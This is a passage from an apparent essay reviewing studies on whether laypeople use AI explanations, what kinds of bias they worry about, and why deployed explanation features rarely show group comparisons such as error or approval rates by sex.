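Participants judged other people more strictly than themselves. They could reduce the bonus of another participant who had accepted a biased recommendation in order to earn more, and on average they took away 13.3% of that person's earnings. The penalty was 51% higher if the person had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendation. Chan's plan set the price of punishing at only one cent for every dollar taken away. Still, the penalties suggest that most of these participants would have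 said in a survey that loan officers should check for bias, including many who had just declined to check.

Chan's experiment casts serious doubt on inferring from survey answers that people will use explanations, at least when those people are decision-makers. Mentioning fairness on a questionnaire probably encourages people to say they want an explanation, but in the experiment, mentioning race and gender made people with a financial interest less likely to open one.

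The results may not apply to loan officers, because the participants were internet users who could earn a dollar, while a real loan officer has a salary, a manager and perhaps a legal duty to check. The results are also weak evidence about applicants, who earn nothing from the bias and may be its victims. The financial incentive accounts for only a small part of the avoidance, since nearly half of the people without it also skipped the explanation.

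A second experiment gives one possible reason for that. Participants had to guess whether a past borrower had repaid, and Chan asked how much they would pay for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. They then learned that the borrower had spent a two-year employment gap taking a full-time professional course. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had based its label on the gap, the label was probably too pessimistic, and participants could find that out only from the explanation.

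Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when Chan led them through the reasoning. People can evidently turn down a useful explanation because they don't see how it would help. The same may be true of an applicant who knows that the bank refused several women with good incomes but doesn't realise that an explanation of her own refusal might help her understand the pattern.

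### Explanations in everyday use

Outside such experiments, people often have little interest in explanations. Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* that people do not naturally accept explanations of AI in their daily lives. When they do seek one, they want it to suit their situation and help them adapt to the system. Wang and colleagues think designers should respect the choice not to use explanations and consider other ways of helping people cope with ambiguous outputs.

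This seems right for a film recommendation, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but people might not ignore an explanation of a refused loan. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular unless they followed a bad outcome, such as a refusal. Someone might therefore ignore explanations for years and then badly want one after a refusal.

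People may also turn down explanations because they can't understand them. *“Good” XAI Design*, a study from the same laboratory as Wang and colleagues' paper, found that its 87 end-users valued comprehensibility more than any other property.

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) followed people using a live system called Squid while it was subject to AI cyberattacks. They made little active use of the explanation features throughout, particularly an overlay designed for the purpose, yet at the end they still said they wanted to understand the AI systems that affect them. On several occasions the features did help someone make an important decision. For example, one user avoided a false alarm by reading a chart correctly.

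Sometimes people don't use an explanation because they never see it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), shift planners tried a prototype that explained its advice, and a few of them did not notice the explanations. Eleven of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. Three complained of too much information. In a usage log, the planners who overlooked the explanations would have looked uninterested in them.

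### From wanting to using

To get from "people say they want explanations that reveal bias" to "people would use them", one has to make several assumptions:

1. The answer expresses a wish that the person really has.
2. The person means roughly the same thing by "bias" as the researcher.
3. The wish is strong enough to outweigh the effort and discomfort of looking.
4. The person will notice the explanation and expect it to show bias.

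The why-not mentality casts doubt on whether people really want explanations that reveal bias, since they may agree to any benefit they are offered. People don't agree to everything on a list, though. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, far more respondents ticked opacity than discrimination as a concern about loan decisions. But that list offered worries, and people may be less selective about benefits that require giving nothing up. The questions that Schmude's participants asked about inputs are stronger evidence of a real wish, because nobody had offered them anything to agree to. Some non-experts do seem to want to know about bias, but the percentages from prompted surveys are probably too high.

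Some people don't know the term "bias". The counsellor who objected to the residence proxy shows that people can recognise unfair treatment without technical vocabulary. But a ticked box is hard to interpret, because the respondent might mean discrimination, incorrect data or an agency that doesn't care about its clients.

People may also fail to recognise an explanation that reveals bias as a good one. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports that participants liked explanations that agreed with what they already believed, such as that income matters for a loan. Some disliked explanations that mentioned gender, marriage or age, because they thought these were irrelevant to the decision. They may have objected to the system using these characteristics, but if they objected only to the explanation, they would prefer one that omitted the evidence of bias.

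The most serious of the four doubts is about how strong the demand is. Chan's participants avoided uncomfortable information, and the Squid users rarely opened explanations that they said they wanted. However, neither group was in the position of a refused applicant, who has lost something and might get it back. That is a good reason to expect stronger demand from refused applicants, and the popularity of counterfactual explanations after a refusal supports it. But an applicant could want such an explanation very much and have no interest in whether the bank discriminates.

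Developers mostly determine whether people notice an explanation, since they can make the button that opens it bigger, but people's expectation that it will show bias depends on what it contains. An applicant who has seen three explanations about income and debts has learned not to look there for discrimination, so if she doesn't open a fourth, that isn't evidence that she doesn't care about discrimination.

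People may also want a safeguard that they don't use themselves. Few people read the inspection certificate in a lift, but most would object if the inspections stopped. If the woman ticked "detect bias" for a similar reason, she wants someone competent to check the bank's system and have the power to change it. The bank could satisfy her by publishing the results of an independent check, even if she never read them.

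## What kinds of bias non-experts are worried about

A person who ticks "detect bias" on a researcher's list could be worried about any of at least seven things. These worries overlap, but a developer would need different information to address each one.

| Kind of bias | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing groups | The training data contain few or no people from a group | A diabetes model learns almost entirely from men's records |
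| Lower accuracy | The system makes more mistakes about one group than another | A face-recognition system misidentifies Asian people more often than white people |
| Worse outcomes | One group gets a good result less often, or gets less of it | A credit-card algorithm gives women lower limits |
| Improper input | The system uses a fact about people that it ought to ignore | A court's risk score counts the criminal records of a defendant's relatives |
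| Stereotyped output | The system's content repeats a generalisation about a group | An image search for "nurse" returns only women |
| Political slant | The system's answers favour one side of a political dispute | A chatbot argues more persuasively for one party's tax plan |
| Deliberate steering | The company makes the system serve its own interests at the user's expense | A shopping assistant puts sponsors' products first |

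AI systems are often less accurate for groups missing from their data, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this. In *Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yuan, Bi and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical system that is right for 95% of patients overall, but for 99% of Asian patients and only 70% of African patients. If those are the only two groups, about 14% of the patients are African (0.86 × 99% + 0.14 × 70% ≈ 95%). An African patient who reads that the system is 95% accurate would greatly overestimate its accuracy for African patients.

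A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still give them different outcomes. A lender's model might predict repayment equally well for men and women, yet approve fewer women because they earn less on average. Equal accuracy doesn't address a person's worry about women's access to credit.

Deliberate steering fits least well with the definition of bias as a difference between groups. A shopping assistant may push sponsored products on all customers equally. Many people would still call it biased, so a survey that asks about bias without defining it will collect complaints about advertising as well as sexism.

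### What people asked for when looking for bias

The most detailed evidence on what laypeople want when they look for bias comes from the interviews behind *EUCA*, which Jin and colleagues also reported in their 2023 paper. Over three months in 2019, they interviewed 32 adults in Greater Vancouver, recruited through advertisements in public libraries, community centres and online community boards. None had technical knowledge of AI or data science. Half were women, and their ages ranged from 19 to 73. Only six used AI at work or in daily life, which would be unusual now that more than a billion people use it.

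In the interviews, participants imagined four tasks: using AI to estimate the price of their house, using it to predict their risk of diabetes, using it to identify birds before a biology exam, and deciding whether to buy a self-driving car. For each task, the researcher gave several reasons for wanting an explanation, such as deciding whether to trust the system, and asked what information the participant would need.

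The researcher then gave a short tutorial on 12 cards, each showing one form of explanation, and asked participants to pick and rank the useful ones. Some cards showed familiar methods, such as feature attribution, rules, and similar, typical or counterfactual examples. A "feature shape" card showed a graph of how the output changes as one input changes, and a "feature interaction" card did this for two inputs together. A decision tree card showed the model's reasoning as a branching diagram. The other four cards gave the input, the output, the system's performance and its training data.

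Bias came up in only two of the tasks, and the researchers described it differently in each. In the diabetes task, the participant doubted whether the software would "perform the same among people with different gender, age, or ethnicity". In the car task, the participant wanted to know whether the autopilot would work in various road, weather and light conditions. This second question is about reliability, because a car that fails in heavy rain fails everyone who drives in it, whatever group they belong to.

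In the diabetes task, participants wanted to know whether the system had learned from people like them. One woman had heard in a class that many studies hadn't looked specifically at women, although diabetes affects men and women differently. She wanted a note with her result if the research behind it mostly covered another group. Participants worried more about this when the prediction used their personal data and when they belonged to a minority.

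They also wanted the system to work equally well for minority subgroups, but they may just have been agreeing with the researchers, who had already described bias as unequal performance. The description didn't mention training data, so participants' interest in who was in the data is better evidence of what people care about. Jin and colleagues don't say how many participants raised it.

At least one participant wanted the system to consider group differences. They knew that some ethnic groups are more prone to diabetes, and said they would be a lot more comfortable using the AI's advice if they could see that it took this into account. If a developer removed ethnicity from the model to make it fairer, this participant would consider it worse, and it might also be less accurate.

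The table shows which cards participants chose for detecting bias. There were 20 responses across the two tasks, and each could include several cards.

| Card | Responses that included it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 12 |
| Performance | 12 |
| Typical example | 10 |
| Similar example | 9 |
| Decision tree | 9 |
| Input | 7 |
| Output | 6 |
| Feature shape | 5 |
| Training dataset | 5 |
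| Rule | 4 |
| Decision flow chart (another way of drawing the tree) | 4 |
| Feature interaction | 3 |
| Counterfactual example | 2 |

Only five responses included the training dataset card, even though participants had said they wanted to know who was in the dataset. This is probably because the card didn't include that information. According to *EUCA*, it showed how the predicted outcomes were distributed in the data, not what sort of people the data described. Some participants also misread the graph even after the researcher had explained it.

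Participants used the example cards as a substitute. The woman who had heard about the lack of research on women said she would become suspicious if the system's typical case were a man with characteristics quite different from hers, and would worry less if the case resembled her.

This is reasonable to try, but one example can't show how many women are in the data or how often the system is wrong about them. Only seven of the 32 participants clearly understood what a typical example was, and most thought it meant another similar case.

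The performance card was a better choice if it showed results for each group separately. The project's web page, *End-Users' Explanation Goals*, quotes a participant who wanted to compare the possible error "for my demographic versus other groups". A low error for their own group would have reassured them. An overall accuracy figure can't offer that reassurance, because it doesn't show how accurate the system is for a particular group, such as African patients in the medical example.

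Participants chose feature attribution just as often, but according to the web page, they wanted to check whether the AI could still detect important features in unusual conditions. The participant quoted there wanted to see what the car had detected at night. So the 12 choices are weak evidence that people expect feature attribution to show discrimination between groups.

The comparison is also unfair to the feature shape, feature interaction and counterfactual example cards. They don't seem to have been available in the car task, so participants could choose them in only some of the 20 responses. In the diabetes task, one participant asked for feature-shape graphs of gender, age and ethnicity. These graphs would show whether the predicted risk changes with each of them, which is a direct way to check whether the model uses an improper input.

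The counts aren't completely reliable either. The web page gives 24 responses for this goal instead of 20, though it also has 12 for both feature attribution and performance. *EUCA* warns against choosing explanations from the counts alone, partly because a few participants picked a card for the facts on it rather than its form. With so few responses from two such different tasks, a lead of 12 to 9 means very little. Participants' comments about the cards are more useful than the ranking, though they all concern imaginary situations.

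### Where people think bias comes from

The Vancouver participants were considering whether a system might be biased, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked people about systems that the press had already reported as biased. They interviewed 24 end-users and 15 engineers, nearly all of them in Taiwan, for 40 to 90 minutes each. The end-users were 12 women and 12 men aged 24 to 55, in jobs from sales to law, and none worked on developing AI. All the end-users had been to university, so they were better educated than the general public.

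The researchers first asked participants about odd or biased results they had come across themselves, then turned to six cases from the news. Three had high stakes: a credit-card algorithm that gave women lower limits, a hiring tool that favoured men, and racially biased software for identifying criminals from their faces. The other three were an image search for "CEO" that showed only men, software that completed sentences according to gender stereotypes, and a translation service that handled gender and culture badly.

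Most of the cases were about gender, so the interviews can't show whether people worry more about gender than about race or politics. Participants also discussed only the cases they could relate to. Yuan and colleagues don't give numbers for most of the views they report, so readers can't tell how many participants "some" refers to.

Many interviewees thought biased results were part of reality. One woman said the image search "just truthfully reflects the gender stereotypes people have", and that the results would change once people's views changed. A man blamed the news media for concentrating on male chief executives. Some thought the biased results were useful because they made a hidden prejudice visible. People who think this way may have little interest in how the algorithm works, since they believe the cause lies outside it.

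Other end-users blamed themselves. When a search gave him unexpected results, one man assumed he had used the wrong keywords, because search engines were now "pretty advanced". Another said that users who fail to notice bias should take responsibility and improve their judgement. Yuan and colleagues point out that bias may thrive if users blame themselves. Self-blame may also help explain why people rarely ask about bias without prompting, because someone who thinks they made a typing mistake has no reason to ask whether the system is unfair.

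A third group suspected that bias came from the people behind the system. One woman thought autocorrection was biased because its designers held stereotypes. She said she wouldn't like it but would probably adjust, because big companies are hard to change. Yuan and colleagues also report that some end-users thought companies had introduced bias on purpose for their own benefit.

The paper's evidence that people suspect deliberate bias is not very convincing. It quotes a man who said that when a whole culture favours certain groups, a company will naturally give them more weight, which sounds more like the view that AI reflects society. Another participant was more clearly suspicious. She wanted to know who owned the data, who had created the program and who would benefit, because there might be a conflict of interest.

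Participants whose own views matched a bias were less likely to see it as a problem. One man thought women's lower credit limits were justified because, he said, women make more impulsive purchases than men, which he called "a rather universal phenomenon". An explanation that listed spending habits as the main factor would probably have confirmed his opinion, so showing people a difference may not be enough to make them recognise it as bias.

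People may knowingly use a biased system if it benefits them. One engineer said he would keep using a system biased towards men because he benefited from it, "even though I know I shouldn't". An end-user, by contrast, said that no one should use a system that was 100% accurate in Asia but 80% accurate for white people and 99% for African Americans. He called it obvious racial discrimination, although he presumably belonged to the best-served group.

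How much people minded a bias also depended on what was at stake. One man thought a biased medical system was very serious because it might miss a cancer, but said of the biased hiring tool that it was unfair, "but it just happened". Yuan and colleagues had classed hiring as high-stakes, so a researcher's view of what is serious may not match a participant's. A woman who had just missed out on a job because of such a tool would presumably consider it more serious than he did.

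Participants were also wary of too many explanations. One woman said people would ignore information about the data if they saw it repeatedly. Another said she would feel looked down upon if a bank told her it had refused her a card because she had recently changed jobs. Several preferred to rely on other people, such as outside professionals who could audit the system or users who had already tried it. One suggested publishing the algorithm for those who could understand it, since users and engineers might both fail to find the problem.

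### What the engineers saw differently

The 15 engineers, only one of them a woman, had between less than a year and 16 years of experience working on AI. They shared the idea that AI reflects society. One called blaming the system "a red herring" and described users as accomplices, because the system takes in whatever people feed it. This view is convenient for engineers, but many of the end-users held it too.

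The main difference was that engineers could suggest specific ways a bias might arise, such as training a translation system on newspapers from a patriarchal culture, or letting a programmer who doesn't understand a business decide what the model should predict. End-users often blamed "the algorithm" without being able to say what was wrong with it. One wondered whether white people's facial features were more prominent on a computer screen.

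They also saw why a fix for bias might fail. The only woman among them said she could replace every "he" in her text data with "he/she", but this would still leave out people who are neither men nor women. She concluded that no model stays free of bias forever, because society's expectations change.

Some end-users blamed themselves for biased results, but almost none of the engineers did. If self-blame keeps people from questioning a system, knowing how such systems go wrong may help them stop blaming themselves.

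The two groups also had different ideas of what users want to know. One engineer said that users don't want to hear why a model performs badly and only want it to be more precise. Most of the engineers who received user feedback described it similarly. Many of the engineers worked for corporate clients and had little direct contact with the people who used their products.

A more precise model isn't necessarily a fairer one. Suppose the medical system in the earlier example had been right for only 97% of Asian patients. Raising that to 99% would improve overall accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points but do nothing for African patients. An engineer who treats every complaint as a request for precision could make this improvement and believe the problem was solved.

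Some engineers did suggest information that would help. One said that developers should reveal when gender has a large effect on a result, but that end-users don't need every detail of the model. Another thought it more important to explain the 20% of cases a system might get wrong than the 80% it handles well.

A third engineer doubted that the hiring tool had rejected women because of their sex, and wondered whether it had screened them out for other reasons. He was distinguishing a worse outcome for women from the improper use of sex as an input. A company might defend itself by showing that it never gives the tool an applicant's sex, but this would not satisfy someone who objects to how few women the tool selects.

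### Which inputs people think are unfair

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 people about software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Respondents judged whether it was fair for the software to use various kinds of information, such as the current charges or the criminal history of the defendant's family and friends.

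Respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties, including whether it was reliable, relevant and something the person had any choice about. From these ratings, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether a respondent would think it fair to use that information.

Discrimination was therefore only one of several reasons for objecting. A defendant may think it unfair to count his brother's convictions because he had no control over them, even if the practice affected every ethnic group equally. Researchers who ask only about race and sex will miss this objection. But respondents disagreed a good deal about which inputs were fair, so developers have no list that everyone accepts.

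People may object to an input in one setting and want it in another because they care whether it is relevant. The participant in the diabetes task wanted the AI to consider ethnicity because it affects diabetes risk. The people who disliked loan explanations mentioning gender or age thought these were irrelevant. Both attitudes are consistent with the view that a system should use a personal characteristic only when there is a good reason to.

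These judgements can also change when people learn more about an input, as happened with the Austrian counsellor and the residence proxy. A survey that only names the inputs may therefore underestimate how many inputs people would object to.

### Political slant and steering by companies

Both sets of interviews are weak evidence of how much people worry about political slant. The diabetes task mentioned gender, age and ethnicity, and none of the six news cases concerned party politics. Both studies also took place before people commonly asked chatbots political questions.

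In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats generally saw the answers as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

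Democrats and Republicans agreed that the answers slanted towards the Democrats' side, which suggests that people weren't just calling any answer they disagreed with biased. The man in Taiwan who defended the lower credit limits did not see a bias that matched his opinions, but nobody had asked him to rate how far the algorithm favoured men. People may be able to recognise a bias they agree with if someone asks them to look for it.

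Respondents were all asked to look for a slant, so the survey results don't show how many would have noticed one in ordinary use or wanted it explained. Companies have since replaced the models used in the survey, and newer ones may lean differently.

The Taiwanese interviews offer some evidence about steering, mostly in complaints about recommendations. One man said Facebook and YouTube show people more of what already interests them, which helps keep customers but harms their thinking. Another complained that searches he made for work led to work-related adverts at home, and said, "I felt like my agency was taken away." These complaints are about a company's power over its users in general, and few of them involve one group being treated worse than another.

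Yuan and colleagues suggest that a platform could show how much of a recommendation comes from the user's past behaviour and how much from paid product placement. This would be a fairly good answer to users who suspect the platform of steering them. An equivalent for a chatbot's political slant would be harder to find, because a user who notices a slant can't tell from the answer whether the company intended it or it came from the training data.

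### An image search that matches the statistics

The image search in the news case showed only men, which is plainly inaccurate. A search whose results match the facts is a harder case. Suppose 30% of a country's chief executives are women, and a search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures, 30 of which show women.

By most of the definitions above, this search isn't biased. Its results include women, and every picture shows a real chief executive. The search engine may not have used anyone's sex as an input. A female chief executive is as likely to appear as a male one, so it is hard to say that women in that job get a worse outcome.

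The order of the pictures could still be a problem. If the first ten all showed men, most users would never see the women further down. A random order would put ten men first only about 2% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to suspect the ranking.

Whether the output is stereotyped depends on whether a stereotype has to exaggerate. If it does, then showing 30 women in 100 pictures of a job is not a stereotype when women hold 30% of those jobs. But someone could reply that a girl who sees mostly men will still learn that the job is for men, and that accurate pictures can discourage her as much as inaccurate ones.

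The company could show 50 women instead. This might please a teacher making a careers poster, but it would mislead a student who wanted to know what the profession looks like today. Some users would also see it as political slant. One of the women in Taiwan similarly worried that cutting the database down to fit what is mainstream today might limit what she could find.

It seems best to call the 30% search an unbiased description of the present, though people may still have good reasons to want something other than a description. The remaining disagreement is about what an image search is for, and explaining how the algorithm works will not settle it.

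The defence depends on comparing the results with the right statistics. The woman who said the search "truthfully" reflects people's stereotypes was comparing it with what people believe, not with who holds the job. If only 10% of the pictures of chief executives on the web showed women, a search that returned 10% women would match the web but could still misrepresent the profession.

Matching existing proportions is also a poor defence when a system makes decisions about people. Another woman in the study distinguished the image search, which only returns results for a keyword, from a hiring tool, which evaluates applicants. If a hiring tool reserved 30% of its shortlist for women because 30% of current chief executives are women, it would hold women back in any year when they were the better candidates. The existing proportion may also be the result of past discrimination.

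## What developers build into explanation features instead

Someone who worries about bias mostly needs information about other people, such as who is in the training data, how often the system is wrong about them and how many of them it rejects. Explanation features usually explain a single output, so most would not answer the questions from the Vancouver, Austrian and Taiwanese interviews.

### What companies usually ship

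Engineers get feature-attribution charts, which use a bar for each input to show how much it contributed to the model's output. The software that draws them is free and takes only a few lines of code to use. The reader is usually the person who built the model and wants to check whether it has learned a pattern that makes no sense.

Applicants refused credit get reason codes, standard phrases that the lender picks from a list, such as "insufficient income" or "short time in current job". American lenders were sending these long before machine learning was common, when a clerk could add up a credit score by hand. A lender with a more complex model can use feature attribution to choose the phrases, but the letter looks much the same.

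Social networks and online shops attach short explanations to adverts and recommendations. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" gives some of the criteria behind an advert, such as an age range or a country. Only people who see the advert can open the explanation, so if a job advert never reaches women over 50, the people with a reason to complain can't open it.

Chatbots that reason before they answer often show a summary of their reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons for not showing users the full reasoning. Each summary covers only one conversation, so a woman who suspects that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women would have to ask again as a man. Even then, one pair of answers would prove little, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

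Software for comparing groups is usually a separate product for data scientists. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, are free programming libraries. A data scientist supplies the model's outputs, the true outcomes and a column with each person's group. The library calculates approval rates, error rates and other fairness metrics for each group, and includes methods for reducing the gaps between groups.

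IBM published its explanation methods in a separate library, AI Explainability 360. Separating explanation from group comparison is reasonable because they require different data, but it also lets a company install the explanation tool without ever running the comparison. A refused applicant could download Fairlearn but wouldn't have the other people's results needed to use it.

### Who the explanations are for

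In 2019, explanations mostly went to engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so came mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.

The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use. Five were for engineers and the other three for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for a borrower, a driver or someone whose post a moderator had deleted. Six of the eight used feature attribution. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation, which describes the whole model, although this makes a fault that affects a whole group easier to see.

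One organisation helped financial institutions check their credit models and hoped eventually to show explanations to borrowers. Bhatt and colleagues give "55% of the decision was decided by your age" as an example of what a customer might hear. They use the sentence only to show the format, and don't mention that age is often a protected attribute. A borrower who heard it would have good reason to suspect discrimination.

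Another organisation, in insurance, wanted to show drivers how it priced people similar to them, which is close to what someone worried about bias would want to see. It tried finding the past drivers who had most influenced each prediction, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out extreme cases that influenced everybody's price. A third organisation found that its clients wanted a measure of fairness alongside explanations, and was building a tool to provide both. So even some of the companies that buy these products wanted group comparisons.

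Designers are better placed than engineers to know what users ask. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. About two-thirds of their products included a general description of the data or the algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions.

This study produced the XAI Question Bank, part of which Schmude and colleagues later showed to people in Austria. Liao and colleagues based the first version on questions that existing explanation methods could answer. Their interviews with designers then added questions it had missed, about possible biases in the data and whether the data covered critical subgroups. The evidence is second-hand and comes from one company, mostly from products for professional users, but those users had not been given bias as an option to select.

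The same designers often ranked information about performance last. They thought lay users would struggle with an accuracy figure, and that a system might do worse in real use than in tests, which could put people off. But the Vancouver participants chose the performance card for detecting bias as often as any other. A bare "92% accurate" may be useless to most people, as the designers thought. A comparison such as "wrong about 1 woman in 10 and 1 man in 50" is easier to understand and much more relevant to bias, but would probably put off even more customers.

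### What practitioners say they want explanations for

More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026, *Position*) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Respondents could give several goals. Of the 34, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, the same share named enhancing trust, 52.9% named debugging or improving the model, and only 8.8% (three people) named complying with regulations.

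The published results list only these four goals, and none of them mentions fairness or bias. This doesn't show that no respondent cared about bias. If the form didn't offer it as an option, someone who had used explanations to look for discrimination would probably have ticked debugging or compliance. Surveys that do offer it can lead respondents to express an interest they wouldn't otherwise have had.

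The survey also covers research better than commercial products, since 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and 17.6% in industry. Respondents had most often aimed their explanations at machine-learning researchers and practitioners (61.8%). Half had aimed them at experts in other fields and 29.4% at non-experts, two groups that Moshkovitz and colleagues count separately.

Feature attribution was again the most popular method, used by 70.6% of the 34 respondents. Respondents tended to choose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Only four had checked their explanations with a user study, and 44.1% had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end-users.

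### What developers produce when they have to write for patients

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers write better explanations when told to write for non-experts. The participants were 194 graduate students on a course about software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work or research experience as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for a device that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes.

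The students had to follow a written policy on explanations. In the first experiment, 124 students received policies that varied in length and stated purpose, and assessed their own compliance. In the second, the other 70 had to write a handbook for nurses or volunteers and a handout for patients, and their grades depended on following the policy.

In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the photograph, often without instructions for reading the highlighting. Across the study, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would make sense only to people who knew machine learning. Grading made students follow the policy more closely but did not make the explanations easier to understand. One student complained that engineers "should be spending more time working on actual systems".

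The researchers had added invented ages and genders to the data so that students could compare groups. In the first experiment, 21% reported results for subgroups by age, gender or severity of the disease. People who worry about bias don't usually have severity in mind, so the share who compared women with men may have been lower than 21%. Some of those who reported accuracy by subgroup never told the nurses which patients to be careful with, so the nurses would have had to find the group with lower accuracy in a table themselves.

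The policy required evidence of accuracy, a description of limitations and a justification for using personal data, but not a comparison between groups. A student could provide all of this without mentioning that the device works less well for women. It seems that regulators or managers who want group results have to ask for them explicitly, along with a plain sentence about what the results mean.

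Explanations often don't help engineers either. *Explainability for Embedding AI* reports a survey in which 21 people, mostly computer-science students, used LIME and SHAP to check a model of house prices. The researcher had planted faults in the data, including false incomes for a quarter of the more expensive homes. Only two participants found a fault using SHAP and one using LIME, though participants generally felt they understood the model.

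### What experts and users expect from an explanation

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online crowd workers what an explanation should be like. The crowd workers all had investing experience and imagined using an AI adviser for their own money. They rated how important 12 properties of an explanation would be for each of five tasks. Most knew little or nothing about explainable AI, although seven were software engineers or data scientists.

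One of the tasks was "model auditing", so the crowd workers considered something close to a search for bias. But an investment adviser is an odd place to look for bias, because it doesn't decide who gets a loan or a job. One expert described the auditing task as checking legal compliance, and none of the 12 properties was about fairness. The ratings therefore can't show whether the crowd workers wanted to look for bias.

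The ratings show what people expect from an explanation when auditing a system. Crowd workers rated faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is true to how the AI works, highest at 4.78 out of 5. Openness about the explanation's limits (4.28) and completeness (4.19) followed, and compactness came last at 2.62. The experts had the same top three and also considered compactness fairly unimportant, at 3.03.

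Reason codes are short and incomplete, and they rarely come with a warning about what they leave out. This makes sense if the reader only wants to know how to get a loan next time, but it makes the codes a poor tool for checking a lender.

Liao and colleagues found a clearer disagreement over personalisation: crowd workers rated it 3.88 across all tasks, while experts rated it 3.14. A company that responded by tailoring explanations more closely to each customer might please people but make bias harder to find, because customers could no longer easily compare their explanations.

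### Demand and supply

The table compares the main things people in the earlier studies wanted to know with what a typical product offers. Some products do better, and many offer nothing.

| What people want to know | Information that would answer it | What products usually show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn from people like me? | The make-up of the training data by sex, age, ethnicity and so on | A general description of the data | Numbers for each group |
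| Is it as accurate for people like me? | Error rates for each group, and how many people the developer tested | One overall accuracy figure | The breakdown by group |
| Do people like me get worse results? | Approval rates for each group, also among applicants with similar finances | The main reasons for one refusal | Everyone else's results |
| Does it use something it shouldn't? | Every input, what each may stand in for and how much it counts | The few most important inputs | Minor inputs and likely proxies |
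| Would a man have got the same answer? | The output for an otherwise similar man | Changes the applicant could make, such as earning more | Any test that changes a protected attribute |
| Is the company steering me? | Who paid, and how payment affects the ranking | A note about the user's past behaviour or the advertiser's target group | The company's own interest |
| Has someone competent checked it? | An independent audit with its findings and any repairs | A statement of principles | The results, and the auditor's name |

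Most of the missing items, such as an approval rate for women, are not explanations in the narrow sense of reasons for an output, so better feature attribution would not supply them. It would help with the row on improper inputs, at least if the company showed all the inputs and said which of them might be proxies.

### Why the gap persists

Companies often don't know which groups their customers belong to. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, although home loans are a major exception. European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. A lender without these data can't fill in the column Fairlearn needs. It can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are wrong for many individuals, and some customers would object to the guessing.

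Missing data is a good reason to omit some comparisons, but it can't explain why a bank does not publish approval rates by age, because banks nearly always know their customers' ages.

Small groups are a separate problem because chance alone can produce a large gap between them. In the earlier example, a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women. At a branch with 20 applicants of each sex, that is 12 men and 9 women. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20), or about 16 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 applicants of each sex, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

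Small groups also raise privacy concerns. If an employer reports that it rejected all three of its disabled applicants, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. Bhatt and colleagues add that some explanations let outsiders infer information about people in the training data, an attack known as model inversion. A company can reduce the first risk by leaving small groups out of its reports, but people in small minorities may have the most reason to want the figures.

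Legal exposure is probably a stronger motive than companies admit. The IBM designers said that explainability could conflict with protecting proprietary data and with legal and marketing concerns about exposing the algorithm. One worried about a product becoming a "victim of trying to be too transparent". Publishing results by group is especially risky. American agencies have long treated it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.75 would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

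Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason not to calculate the ratio. They can't be forced to reveal a figure they don't have, and if they calculate it, find a problem and start fixing it, they have created evidence against themselves. Some protection for companies that test and repair their systems might therefore lead to more testing, though it shouldn't let them hide the results indefinitely.

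Companies also worry that people will game the system. As with selection tests, this is a fair concern about disclosing how the system scores people, but it doesn't apply to disclosing group results.

Habit also explains some of the gap. Developers use the tools that are easiest to install, and researchers mostly produce more tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a study with users. Some engineers, like one of those in Taiwan, also believe that users only want the model to be more precise. Developers who don't test an explanation on its intended users won't find out if it answers the wrong question.

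### Whether testing would serve people better

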